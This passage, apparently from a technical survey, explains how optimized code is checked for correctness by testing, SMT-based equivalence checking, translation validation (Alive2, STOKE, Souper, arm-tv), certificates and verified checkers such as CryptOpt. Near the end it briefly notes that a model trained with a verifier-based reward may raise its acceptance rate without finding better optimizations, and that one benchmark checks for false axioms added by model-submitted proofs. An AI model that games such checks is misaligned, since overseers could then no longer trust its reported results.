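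Random tests can also give strong guarantees when any two programs that differ must differ on a large share of inputs. For example, suppose two programs compute different polynomials of degree at most d, with arithmetic modulo a prime p. Subtracting one polynomial from the other gives a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which is zero at no more than d points, so the programs agree on at most d of the p possible inputs. One random test therefore misses the difference with probability at most d/p, which is below one in 10^15 when d = 1,000 and p = 2^61 − 1.

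*Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) includes a check of this kind for sorting. The output of a sorting program is right if it is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. The order is easy to check. To compare the contents, the tester turns each list a₁, …, aₙ into the polynomial

(z − a₁)(z − a₂)…(z − aₙ) mod p

and evaluates both polynomials at the same random z. Rearranging a list does not change its polynomial. The prime has to be larger than any number in the lists, or different numbers could count as equal.

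Suppose a faulty program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 4. This output is in order and its sum is still 6, so checking the sum would not reveal the error. The two polynomials differ by 2(z − 1), which is zero only at z = 1. With p = 101, a random z reveals the error 100 times out of 101. Bingmann, Marianczuk and Sanders used this product in *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2020) when measuring the speed of small sorting routines, so that they did not have to copy every list before sorting it.

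The same idea can compare two programs that only add, subtract and multiply modulo a prime, since such programs compute polynomials. It does not work for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, because the modulus, 2^32, is not prime. With that modulus, the polynomial 2^31·x has degree one but is zero for every even x. Comparisons and jumps also remove the guarantee, because they let two programs differ on a single input, as the two versions of signum do.

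### Sorting networks and AlphaDev

A sorting network sorts a fixed number of items with a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps. Each step takes two positions and puts the smaller item first. The 0-1 principle, which *Zig-zag Sort* (2014) uses in its proof of correctness, implies that a network sorts every input if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. So 256 tests are enough for eight items, compared with 40,320 for all orderings of eight different numbers.

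To see why, suppose that a network puts a number b ahead of a smaller number a in its output. Now suppose we replace every input that is at least b with 1 and all the others with 0. This replacement never reverses the order of two items, so every compare-and-swap step still has the same effect. The network therefore puts a 1 ahead of a 0, so it fails to sort this list of zeros and ones.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system used to search for sorting routines shorter than sorting networks. AlphaDev builds a program one x86 instruction at a time and learns from a reward for correctness and speed. It found a 17-instruction routine for sorting three numbers, where the best human version had 18, and a 42-instruction routine for five, where the best human version had 46. For four numbers,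 it matched the human record of 28.

The 0-1 principle does not apply to these programs. The x86 instructions they use do not compare and swap in one step, so one instruction compares two values and others then move values depending on the result. The paper's supplement gives a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. Call the four inputs a, b, c and d. The program's first output is c if c is less than the larger of b and d, and otherwise the smallest of a, b and d. This is always right with zeros and ones, because c can be less than another item only if c is 0. On 4, 3, 2, 1, the program compares 2 with 3 and outputs 2 instead of 1. Its full output is 2, 2, 3, 4.

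For three to five numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues instead tested every possible ordering, including those with ties. There are 13 orderings of three numbers, 75 of four and 541 of five. Passing these tests proves that a program sorts correctly, because the programs only copy and compare numbers and never use a register before giving it a value. Their behavior can therefore depend only on the order of the inputs, so 13 tests cover all 2^96 combinations of three 32-bit numbers. For six to eight numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues proved a modified 0-1 principle. It holds for programs in which, whenever a comparison on zeros and ones finds two equal values, the conditional moves that rely on it involve only that value. They restricted the search to such programs.

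Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, found such routines about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev, on an ordinary notebook computer. They also argue that a program is correct for all inputs if it sorts every ordering of different numbers, so that testing ties is unnecessary. That is not true of every program in the language they define. The following one sorts two different numbers in r1 and r2 correctly, using a spare register s:

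```
cmp   r1, r2
cmovl s, r1      (if r1 was less, copy r1 to s)
cmovg s, r2      (if r1 was greater, copy r2 to s)
cmovg r2, r1     (if r1 was greater, copy r1 to r2)
mov   r1, s
```

If both numbers are 5, none of the conditional moves happens. The last instruction then copies whatever s held before into r1, and one of the 5s is lost. The routine for three numbers that Ullrich and Hack print does handle ties correctly. They also prove that a routine for four numbers needs at least 20 instructions, not counting loads and stores. Ties don't affect that proof, because a program that fails on distinct numbers is wrong however it handles ties.

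Mankowitz and colleagues translated AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++, and LLVM's C++ library adopted them. The exhaustive tests they released are for the original machine instructions, so the results apply to the library only if the translation is correct and the compiler handles it correctly.

Later critics questioned the routines' length and speed more than their correctness. Mankowitz and colleagues had concluded from a brute-force search that no program for sorting three numbers is shorter than 17 instructions. Neri (2023) presented two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. The search had used pruning rules and a limited set of instructions, so one of these must have excluded the shorter programs. Neri also wrote an 18-instruction version, and AlphaDev's took about 6% longer in his benchmark. A programmer known as zeux (2023)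 found that saving the one instruction made no difference to speed.

AlphaDev also produced a routine that decodes integers from a compact format of up to five bytes. It runs about three times as fast as the human version. Mankowitz and colleagues judged correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. Unlike the 13 orderings of three numbers, these 80 inputs do not represent all the others, because the routine does arithmetic on the values themselves. Five bytes can hold 2^40 values. Testing every candidate on all of them would have made the search far too slow, but testing only the final routine would take about three hours at 100 million tests a second.

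## Proving equivalence with an automatic solver

Testing every input becomes impractical once the input reaches about two 32-bit numbers. A checker can still cover every input by analyzing formulas instead of running the programs. The usual tool is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula about numbers, bits or arrays true. The checker builds a formula that is true exactly when the two programs produce different outputs, and the solver looks for values that make it true.

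### From two programs to one formula

The checker represents each input as a bit-vector, a fixed-length row of bits, and gives both programs the same inputs. It writes each instruction as an equation for the new contents of a register or flag in terms of the old contents. Together these equations express every live output in terms of the inputs. The checker then adds the condition that at least one live output differs between the programs, and runs the solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they are a counterexample, an input for which the programs produce different live outputs. If it establishes that no such values exist, this proves that the programs produce the same live outputs for every input, as long as the equations describe the instructions correctly and the solver works correctly.

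The two versions of signum show how this works. Let s be the sign bit of x, and let y be 2x mod 2^32, the value in d0 after the first instruction. Both versions return −2s plus a final flag. In the correct version, with `negx`, the flag is 1 when y + s is not zero. In the faulty version, with `neg`, it is 1 when y is not zero. The versions therefore disagree only if:

y = 0 and s = 1.

The only 32-bit number that becomes zero when doubled and has a sign bit of 1 is −2^31. A solver can derive this input from the formula without running either program.

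Solvers usually turn each bit into a true-or-false variable and each operation into many small constraints on those variables. They set some variables, work out what follows, and back up when they reach a contradiction. They also record which settings caused the contradiction so that they never try that combination again. One such record can rule out billions of inputs. Massalin's Boolean check ran out of memory because it wrote each output bit directly in terms of the input bits. If every carry has its own variable, a 32-bit addition needs only a few hundred short constraints. This makes the formula easy to write, but solving it can still take exponential time.

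Translation validation applies this method to a compiler by checking one particular output against its input, instead of proving the compiler correct. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) considered it impractical to prove all of LLVM correct, with its roughly 2.6 million lines of C++. Their tool, *Alive2*, checks LLVM's optimizations one function at a time.

Because LLVM has undefined behaviour, Alive2 has to check refinement. It runs a series of smaller queries. The first checks that the preconditions can be true, since otherwise every candidate would pass. Later queries check, for example, that the new function has undefined behaviour only where the old one did, and that the results match wherever the old result was an ordinary value. Undef makes the queries harder because, for every result the new function can produce, there must be a choice of undef values that makes the old function produce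 the same result. Solvers have much more trouble with formulas that combine "for every" and "there is" in this way.

### Rewrites that fail on four-bit numbers

Alive, the forerunner of Alive2, checks general rewrite rules. A developer writes a rule as two code templates and a precondition, and Alive either proves the rule or gives a counterexample. *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, a talk on a 2015 paper by Lopes, Menendez, Nagarakatte and Regehr, begins with a rule that looks like school algebra:

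(x × 2^c) / d → x / (d / 2^c)

The two sides are equal for real numbers, but integer division discards the remainder. For 4-bit numbers, Alive gives the counterexample x = 0, c = 3, d = 7. The left side is 0 / 7, which is 0. On the right, 7 / 8 rounds down to 0, so the program divides by zero and its behaviour is undefined.

Requiring that 2^c divide d exactly does not make the rule correct. LLVM had a rule with this precondition, and Alive found that it was wrong. Signed 4-bit numbers run from −8 to 7, so 2^3 does not fit, and its bit pattern stands for −8. When x = −1, c = 3 and d = −8, the original code computes −1 × 8 = −8 and then −8 / −8 = 1. The new code computes −8 / −8 = 1 and then −1 / 1 = −1. The same failure occurs with 32-bit numbers when c = 31.

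A counterexample with small numbers is easy to check by hand. But a proof for 4-bit numbers does not establish the rule for 32-bit numbers, so the checker has to prove the rule separately for each width where it can apply.

The talk also follows a new optimization that a developer proposed for LLVM in August 2014. It sped up one benchmark by 3.8%. The rule replaced two comparisons with one:

(A + C1 < C3) or (A + C2 < C3)

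The new code clears the one bit of A at which C1 and C2 differ, adds the larger of C1 and C2, and compares the sum with C3. The first version required only that C1 and C2 differ in a single bit. Alive found a counterexample with A = 0, C1 = 10, C2 = 2 and C3 = 5. The original code's second comparison is 2 < 5, so it returns true, but the new code tests 10 < 5 and returns false. The developer's second version was also wrong. Alive proved the third version correct. It had six preconditions but still applied to the code in the benchmarks.

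Lopes and his co-authors translated 334 of the 1,028 rules in LLVM's main peephole optimizer into Alive. Eight were wrong, and Alive proved the rest correct. Six of the eight were among the 44 rules they translated from the file on multiplication, division and remainders. For another 70 rules, Alive found that the new code could carry stronger guarantees than the developers had given it, such as that an operation never overflows. Later optimizations can use these guarantees.

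### STOKE and counterexample-guided search

A superoptimizer may need to judge millions of candidates, and a solver is too slow to check them all. In *Stochastic Superoptimization*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013) found that a solver could make fewer than 100 checks a second on their benchmarks, while their emulator could run almost 500,000 tests a second. Their superoptimizer, STOKE, therefore uses tests to guide the search and runs the solver only on candidates that pass all of them.

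STOKE searches through x86 programs by making random changes. It may replace an operation or one of its operands, swap two instructions, or replace or remove a whole instruction. Each candidate R has a cost:

cost(R) = eq(R) + perf(R)

The first term measures how far R is from being equivalent to the reference, and is zero for an equivalent program. The second is lower for programs that should run faster, based on the average delay of each instruction. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, STOKE keeps it with probability e^(−0.1Δ), so a change that raises the cost by 10 has a 37% chance of being kept. This lets the search pass through worse programs on the way to better ones.

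For most candidates, eq(R) is the number of wrong bits in the live outputs, added up over 32 test inputs, plus penalties for crashes and for reading undefined registers. If the correct output is 1111 and a candidate gives 0111, its score on that test is 1. STOKE also gives credit for a right answer in the wrong register. A candidate that leaves 0000 in the output register but 1111 in another one gets a small penalty instead of 4. On one benchmark, when the version with this credit had found a program that passed every test, the version without it had done only slightly better than random search.

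When a candidate gets every bit right on every test, STOKE runs the solver. If the solver finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the tests, so that later candidates with the same mistake fail without another call to the solver. Schkufza and colleagues report that a few failed checks were usually enough to produce tests that predicted the solver's result well. Most later superoptimizers use some form of this technique, which is called counterexample-guided search.

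The score can mislead the search. If the task is to round a number up to the next power of two, every correct answer has a single 1 among its bits, so a program that always returns zero scores well because it is wrong by only one bit per test. STOKE could not find a correct program for this task or two similar ones from scratch. But a misleading score can only waste time or make the search miss a speedup, because a candidate must still pass the solver's check to be accepted.

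The search has two phases because the best programs may look nothing like the reference. In the first, STOKE starts from random instructions and looks only for correct programs. In the second, it starts from the reference and any correct programs it has found, and tries to make them faster.

STOKE's best-known result is a routine for Montgomery multiplication, used in cryptography, from the OpenSSL library. The routine multiplies a 64-bit number by another given as two 32-bit halves, then adds two more numbers to the 128-bit product. The GCC compiler at its `-O3` setting, which turns on heavy optimization, builds the product from four smaller multiplications. STOKE started from 116 lines of unoptimized code and found an 11-instruction program with a single multiplication. It is 16 lines shorter than GCC's version, runs 1.6 times as fast, and is slightly faster than the version experts wrote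 by hand. One of its instructions, `mov edx, edx`, clears the upper half of the larger register that contains edx on this processor, though it looks useless because it copies a register to itself.

Multiplication is hard for solvers, and the one STOKE used could not handle two or more 64-bit multiplications in one formula. Schkufza and colleagues therefore treated 64-bit multiplication as an uninterpreted function, which means the solver may assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This is sound, since a proof that works for every operation also works for multiplication. But it makes the checker reject many correct rewrites, such as replacing a × b with b × a.

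Schkufza and colleagues state that STOKE automatically verified the Montgomery routine against the unoptimized code. If that code also used four multiplications, as GCC's version did, their stated rule would not be enough to show that the four add up to the single large product, and they do not explain what further fact the proof used.

STOKE also works only on code without loops. In a loop that doubles every number in a linked list, it could improve only the body, so its code still copied the current position to and from memory on every pass. GCC's code was faster because it kept the position in a register.

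### Souper

STOKE uses a solver only to check programs, but a solver can also help write them. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes Souper, which uses one this way for fragments of LLVM code that compute integers. Souper first tries to replace each fragment with a constant or one of the inputs, which needs no new instructions. It then tries replacements with one new instruction, then two, and so on.

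For each size, the solver receives a set of instructions and has to choose how to connect them and what constants to use. In one of the paper's examples, a function computes either 3z + z or 2z + 2z, depending on a condition. Suppose the solver is looking for a replacement of the form z << k, which shifts z left by k places. The search might go as follows:

1. The solver looks for a k that works for z = 0. Every k does, and it picks k = 0.
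2. A second query checks whether z << 0 is right for every z. It fails at z = 1, where the answer should be 4.
3. The solver now needs a k that works for z = 1 as well, and finds k = 2.
4. The second query finds no counterexample, so z << 2 is a correct replacement.

In the general method, each counterexample becomes a further requirement. Sasnauskas and colleagues describe a variant that rules out each program that fails the check. With either method, the solver can find an unusual constant without trying every possible value.

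The example also depends on a record, separate from the arithmetic, that both terms come from the same branch. Without it, the solver would have to allow for 3z + 2z as well, and no single shift would be right. Souper records such links. It also turns the conditions of earlier branches into preconditions, so if the program has already established that x is less than y, the replacement only has to be correct in that case. This leaves people with fewer preconditions to justify themselves.

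Souper treats undef as zero. This is safe when undef appears explicitly in the reference, because a replacement that is correct for zero gives one of the results the reference allowed. However, Souper does not account for ordinary-looking inputs that might be undef, and a checker with this gap would accept y + y in place of 2*y. Sasnauskas and colleagues thought the approximation acceptable because undef mostly comes from uninitialized memory, which Souper does not model.

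When used to build LLVM itself, Souper found about 7,900 distinct optimizations and applied them 85,000 times. For this experiment, the researchers limited it to replacing values with constants. The resulting Clang compiler was 4.4% smaller but, for reasons they could not explain, about 2% slower. The first build with Souper often took 5 to 25 times as long as usual. Souper stores its results, including its failures, and once they were stored, building LLVM took about nine minutes, compared with eight without Souper.

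Several standard benchmark programs misbehaved after Souper optimized them, unless the researchers stopped it from exploiting undefined behaviour. Some of those programs were known to have undefined behaviour, for which refinement allows any result. So a proof of refinement protects a program's users only if the program is well defined.

Compiler developers can also use Souper to find optimizations to add by hand. To look for ones missing from Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler, the researchers extracted 15,846 different code fragments from major parts of Windows. Souper found more efficient versions of 935 within a one-minute limit. Visual C++ already had many of these optimizations. The researchers chose 40 of the others, rewrote each by hand as a general rule, proved the rule with Alive and added it to the compiler. The new rules shrank a Windows 10 build by about 0.02%.

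*EPSO* applies the same approach to BPF programs. It enumerates short candidates that match the reference on a set of tests, discards any that the operating system's safety rules would forbid, and sends the rest to a solver, whose counterexamples become new tests. It also abandons partial programs that cannot be completed correctly, such as one in which three registers still hold the wrong values and there is room for only two more instructions. EPSO does this slow search in advance and stores the results as 795 rewrite rules, which it can apply quickly. The rules made programs 24% smaller on average than the output of the Clang compiler.

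### Loops

A formula of this kind describes a fixed number of steps, but a loop may run any number of times. Alive2 therefore unrolls loops, writing out the loop body a fixed number of times in both programs, and ignores runs that would need more passes. If it finds no counterexample, it has proved refinement only for runs within that limit. This bounded validation is not sound for loops, because it can accept a candidate that goes wrong on a later pass.

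The right unrolling limit depends on the optimization. Two passes may be enough when the optimizer leaves the loop's structure alone. But if it combines 32 passes of the original loop into one pass of the new loop, Alive2 has to unroll the original 64 times to cover two passes of the new one. Higher limits make the formulas larger, so more checks run out of time or memory.

A proof by induction can cover any number of passes. Dahiya and Bansal, in *Black-box equivalence checking across compiler optimizations* (2017), use a simulation relation, a list of facts linking the two programs at matching points. In their example, a loop goes through an array g and adds each positive number to a variable `sum`. The original updates `sum` in memory each time. GCC's version keeps the total in a register r and writes it to memory once, after the loop. At the top of the loop, the relation is roughly:

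r equals the original's `sum`, both programs are at the same position, and the rest of memory agrees.

The checker has to show that a proposed relation between the two programs' states holds when the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the final contents of memory are equal. If all three are true, the programs end with the same memory contents however many passes they make.

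This proof also needs an assumption about undefined behaviour. If the loop ran past the end of the 144-element array, it might reach the place where `sum` is stored, and the two versions would read different values there. C leaves such an access undefined, so the checker may assume that it never happens. When Dahiya and Bansal left out assumptions of this kind, the share of functions they could validate fell by 15 to 52 percentage points in the cases they compared.

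Checking a simulation relation is much easier than finding one. Dahiya and Bansal's tool guesses possible facts, discards those it cannot prove, and tries other matching points if the proof fails. Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so no checker for programs with loops can be both sound and complete. Dahiya and Bansal chose soundness because a superoptimizer would otherwise produce wrong code. Alive2 was designed to find bugs in LLVM without sending its developers false alarms, so it misses some bugs. An overseer who wants to approve code needs a sound checker, or at least needs to know when a proof covers only a few passes of a loop.

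Dahiya and Bansal tested their checker on 26,007 pairs of functions, each with an unoptimized and an optimized version from one of four compilers. The checker had no information about which optimizations the compiler had used. It validated 76% of the pairs at the compilers' `-O2` setting and 72% at `-O3`, which optimizes more heavily. Most of the failures were timeouts after five hours, while half of the successful checks took 8.5 seconds or less. The checker did much better on small functions, validating 97% of those with up to about 105 lines of machine code. The experiment uncovered only one bug in GCC and two suspected bugs in Intel's compiler, so nearly all the code it failed to validate was probably correct.

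These rates also come from a favourable selection of code. Dahiya and Bansal avoided programs with much floating-point arithmetic and turned off inlining, which copies one function into another. Their method also cannot validate optimizations that substantially reorder a loop's passes, such as loop tiling, which works through the data in blocks.

### Memory

Memory is difficult because a program may write through one pointer and read through another. The checker must determine whether they refer to the same place, and each new pointer multiplies the possibilities. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) extended Alive2 to handle such code. It represents a pointer as a block number and an offset, where each block is one variable or one piece of allocated memory. Once the loops are unrolled, a function can touch only a limited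 number of blocks, so a few bits are enough for the block number.

In the main example, a function allocates memory, stores 42 there, calls another function, writes 37 through the pointer it gets back, and returns the value in the allocated memory. LLVM removes the allocation and returns 42. This is correct because the function never gave the new memory's address to any other code, and LLVM's rules do not allow other code to guess it. In the formula, the new block has a number beginning with 1, and every block from outside the function has a number beginning with 0. The solver therefore does not have to consider the case where writing 37 overwrites the 42.

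This work found 21 new bugs in LLVM's memory optimizations, 10 of which developers had fixed by publication. In one, the original code copied 64 bits, but the optimized code copied only 32.

To keep the formulas manageable, Lee and colleagues also made assumptions that are not always true. For example, they assumed that the addresses of memory allocated inside the function begin with 1 and that all other addresses begin with 0. A candidate that relied on this pattern could pass the check and fail on a real machine. They considered this acceptable because LLVM's optimizer has limited reasoning ability and because they did not regard the compiler as malicious. Both reasons are weaker for a superoptimizer, which might find such a pattern by trying millions of candidates.

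### Bugs that passed LLVM's own tests

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's test suite. LLVM already passes these tests, but they mostly compare the text of the optimized code with what a developer expected, so a test passes if the developer expected a wrong optimization. Alive2 reported 121 refinement failures, 15 of which came from errors in Alive2 or from tests that were meant to fail when an outside tool ran them. The researchers traced the failures to their causes and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed when the paper appeared. The largest group, 43 failures, came from optimizations that are wrong when a value is undef.

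One bug involved code that added four 8-bit numbers a, b, c and d in order, with each addition marked as never overflowing. LLVM changed the sum to (a + c) + (b + d) and kept the markings. With 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original running total is 0, then 100, then 0, which stays within the 8-bit range of −128 to 127. The new code adds 100 and 100 first, which overflows and produces poison. The developers fixed the bug by removing the markings from the new code.

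The researchers also tested how often Alive2 misses bugs. They picked 36 known bugs at random, and Alive2 caught 29. Five of the seven it missed came from its assumption that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even when it has their addresses. Another appeared only after about 65,000 passes through a loop, and the last involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 does not support.

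Alive2 compares LLVM code with LLVM code, so it does not cover the last stage of compilation, which produces machine instructions. Berger, Briles and colleagues built arm-tv to check this stage for 64-bit ARM processors (*Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend*, 2025). It compiles an LLVM function to ARM code, translates the ARM code back into LLVM's language, and uses Alive2 to check that the result refines the original function.

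The translation back has to preserve what the processor does in every case. ARM's division instruction returns zero when the divisor is zero, but LLVM's division has undefined behaviour there. If arm-tv translated one directly into the other, it would add undefined behaviour that the machine code does not have. It therefore adds explicit tests for such cases, and a single ARM division becomes nine LLVM instructions. At the start of a function, arm-tv also puts arbitrary values in every register whose contents the calling rules do not fix, so that the solver can use any values that would expose an error.

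Berger and colleagues found 46 bugs that made LLVM produce wrong ARM code, and developers had fixed 41 of them. They found most of the bugs by running arm-tv on randomly generated or altered programs. One bug affected a function that should compute (x | 65536) & 1520220788. The ARM code instead computed x & (x | 65536), which always equals x.

Another bug would have been harder to find by testing. The LLVM code replaced one element of a 16-byte vector and wrote the vector back to memory. The ARM code wrote only the changed byte, at the vector's address plus the element's position. This is faster and works for positions 0 to 15. For larger positions, the vector becomes poison under LLVM's rules, but the ARM code overwrote unrelated memory, which an attacker might have been able to exploit. A test would reveal the error only if it used such a position and checked the memory that was overwritten.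 LLVM now reduces the position to the range 0 to 15 before writing.

### When the solver gives no answer

A solver may also run out of time or memory, or return "unknown". This is common with ordinary programs. Lopes and colleagues compiled five applications, including the SQLite database, and ran Alive2 on every function that an optimization had changed, with a limit of one minute for each call to the solver. Added together, their results were:

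| Outcome | Pairs of functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validated, within the loop limit | 5,364 | 22% |
| Refinement failed | 84 | 0.3% |
| Timeout | 5,472 | 23% |
| Out of memory | 462 | 2% |
| Feature that Alive2 did not support | 12,840 | 53% |

In a few other cases, the solver gave up. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of validated pairs by less than 5%. Timeouts also depend heavily on the kind of code. With a limit of ten minutes, 3.1% of arm-tv's checks on functions from LLVM's tests timed out, compared with 40% on functions from a standard set of benchmark programs, which are larger and use pointers more heavily.

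Tool builders have tried several ways to get more answers. Dahiya and Bansal run two different solvers in parallel and use whichever finishes first. Souper skips any fragment whose description is longer than about a kilobyte, because very large queries rarely finish. Alive2 often treats an operation it does not support as an unknown function that may return anything. If the solver then finds a counterexample that depends on that function, Alive2 lists the operations that prevented a verdict instead of reporting a bug, since the real operation might not behave that way.

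When the solver reaches no verdict, the next step depends on the purpose of the check. Someone looking for compiler bugs can move on to the next function, but a superoptimizer has to keep the reference program. An overseer should also keep it, and should not treat a report of "no errors found" as a proof unless the report separates completed proofs from timeouts.

The same limits apply when a language model proposes the code. The 38.2% acceptance rate that Ye and colleagues cite is for LLM-Vectorizer, in which a language model rewrites loops to process several numbers at once and Alive2 checks the result. Such loops are hard for Alive2 because it has to unroll the original many times to cover even a few passes of the new version. A more recent system, LLM-VeriOpt, also uses Alive2 during training, rewarding a model for optimizations that Alive2 can verify. This reward favors code that Alive2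 can handle, which may raise the acceptance rate even if the model finds no better optimizations.

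## Certificates and verified checkers

Anyone can confirm a counterexample from a solver by running both programs on that input. But when a solver reports that no counterexample exists, it usually supplies no evidence, so an overseer has to trust the solver, which is a large and complicated program. This weakens the second premise, because that answer lets new code into use. Builders have responded either by making the untrusted program supply evidence with each answer or by proving the checker correct.

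### Answers that come with evidence

A certificate is evidence that comes with a result and that a simple program can check without repeating the search. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by giving two factors:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

By a well-known account, Frank Nelson Cole spent three years of Sundays finding the factors of 2^67 − 1. Anyone can check the multiplication by hand without knowing how he found them.

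A test result is weaker evidence than a proof. The number 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but its smallest factor is above 100 million, so dividing it by every number from 2 to 100 million leaves a remainder each time. A program that printed only "not prime" would be right, but a reader would have to trust the program or repeat its work. Users often face the same choice when a solver reports that two programs are equivalent.

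A certificate supports only one claim. Cole's multiplication of two factors proves that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but it doesn't prove that the factors themselves are prime. A certificate that a candidate program is correct has to cover every input, so it may be very long.

McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer (2011) developed the idea for ordinary software in *Certifying Algorithms*. Given an input x, a certifying algorithm returns an output y and a certificate w, and a separate checker accepts only if w proves that y is right for x. Euclid's method, for example, gives 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. A certifying version also returns the numbers 4 and −5, because:

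18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198

The checker confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the right-hand side of this equation, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. A user has to understand this argument only once, and can then accept any answer that passes the check, even from a program full of bugs.

Mehlhorn and Näher learned the value of certificates from their software library, LEDA. An early version of its test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines wrongly reported that one such network could not. Later versions supplied either a layout without crossings or a part of the network that makes one impossible.

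Necula and Lee (1996) applied certificates to machine code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They wanted an operating system to run small programs from untrusted sources inside its kernel, where a stray memory access could crash the machine. In their scheme, proof-carrying code, the operating system publishes a safety policy, and the program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The operating system then derives a formula from the program's instructions, which is true only if every step is safe, and checks that the attached proof proves this formula.

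Suppose the policy guarantees that every network packet has at least 64 bytes and forbids reading past the end of a packet. For an instruction that reads byte 12, the formula requires 12 to be less than the packet's length whenever that length is at least 64. If someone changes the instruction to read byte 500, the system derives a different formula, which the old proof does not prove. Necula and Lee tried this on programs that filter packets. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the program ran at full speed with no further checks.

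These proofs showed only that a filter was safe, so one that wrongly discarded every packet could still have passed. A superoptimizer can use the same arrangement if its policy requires the new code to be equivalent to the reference.

### Keeping the trusted part small

People usually build such proofs in a proof assistant, a program that helps them write formal proofs and checks every step. Proof assistants are large, and much of their code searches for proofs automatically. According to *HOL Light from the foundations* (Harrison, 2023), a prover becomes far more reliable if its correctness depends on only a small amount of code. There are two established ways to do this.

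Under the de Bruijn criterion, a proof assistant writes out the whole proof in elementary steps, and a small independent program checks them. The proof may fill megabytes, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows one of a few logical rules. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, points out that someone who completely distrusts the proof can write this checker. The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) meets the criterion.

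The LCF architecture is named after a proof assistant that Robin Milner and his collaborators built in Edinburgh in the 1970s. Milner's previous system stored whole proofs and repeatedly ran out of memory, on a computer that could address little more than a megabyte. LCF carried out each step but stored only the resulting theorem. To prevent false theorems, Milner made "theorem" a data type whose values only a small part of the program, the proof kernel, could create.

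HOL Light uses this design. One function in its kernel takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns the theorem a = c. Other code may call the kernel's functions in any order. If that code has a bug, it may fail or prove something useless, but the programming language gives it no other way to make a theorem. According to the documentation of mlkem-native, a cryptographic library that relies on HOL Light, the kernel has about 400 lines of code, 10 rules and 3 axioms.

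An LCF system normally leaves no certificate for others to check later, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel. Separate tools can, however, record HOL Light's steps. Whether or not a system leaves a certificate, its users can add axioms, and a false axiom can make any statement provable. The benchmark in *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares HOL Light's list of axioms before and after running each proof that a language model submits.

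Neither design depends on where a proof came from. Harrison describes outside tools that search for an answer and pass the kernel a certificate to check. One can also prove a checking program correct once and then run it without producing a proof each time.

### CryptOpt

In *CryptOpt*, Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023) paired a random search with a checker that they had proved correct in Coq. CryptOpt optimizes the arithmetic behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which web browsers use to set up secure connections. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, on numbers too big for one register, so a single multiplication can take hundreds of instructions. The code has no loops or branches, partly because a branch that depends on a secret could reveal the secret through timing.

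The reference program comes from Fiat Cryptography, a framework in Coq that generates simple programs for a chosen prime and proves that they do the arithmetic correctly. CryptOpt translates one of these programs into x86-64 code, choosing the instructions and their order at random. It then makes small changes, such as moving an operation to another point where its inputs are ready or using a different instruction for it. Unlike STOKE's random changes, which usually break a program, these should never alter what the program computes. The search therefore never has to pass through incorrect programs, and it can handle functions with more than a thousand instructions.

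CryptOpt runs the old and new versions repeatedly on the actual processor, in random order, and keeps the new version unless its median time is slower. For each function, it starts 20 searches of 1,000 changes each, then continues the most successful search for another 180,000 changes. Timing real runs captures effects that a model of the processor might omit. Noise in the timings can affect which changes the search keeps, but it doesn't affect the checker.

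In one of the paper's examples, two changes shorten a program from 17 instructions to 11. The program adds numbers that each fill two registers, and adding the lower halves may produce a carry that must be added to the upper half. The original version does a second lower-half addition before using the carry from the first. Since this would overwrite the carry flag, the program has to save the carry in a register and add it separately. One change moves the upper-half addition one place earlier, so a single add-with-carry instruction can add the upper halves and the carry together. The other change uses a plain addition in place of an instruction that needed the carry flag cleared beforehand.

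The checker symbolically executes the reference program and the candidate, recording every value they compute in one shared graph. Before adding an expression to the graph, it puts the expression in a standard form, for example by removing additions of zero and sorting the terms of a sum. If the reference computes a + b + c and the candidate computes (b + c) + a, both become the same list of three terms and so the same node. The checker also tracks how large each value can be, so it can identify carries that are always zero. It accepts the candidate if each of its outputs is the same node as the corresponding output of the reference.

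The checker is much simpler than an SMT solver. It never splits a problem into cases, and it rejects any program with a jump. It handles only memory addresses at a fixed distance from the stack pointer or from one of the function's arguments, so it doesn't need to work out whether two arbitrary pointers overlap. Kuepper and colleagues chose a simple checker partly so that they could prove it correct. Some solvers can produce proofs for Coq to check, but in the team's experience such tools were slow on large numbers, and an error in producing the proof could make a correct answer unusable.

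### What CryptOpt's proof covers

The final theorem concerns only the original mathematical program and the x86-64 code, not the graph or Fiat Cryptography's intermediate language. It assumes that the registers and memory hold the inputs in the expected places and that the pointers to the output and the stack are valid. It guarantees that, when the code finishes, the output arrays hold the right values, the registers the calling program relies on are unchanged, and the code has changed no memory except its outputs and its own stack space. These guarantees determine which outputs are live, so an overseer does not have to work that out for each candidate.

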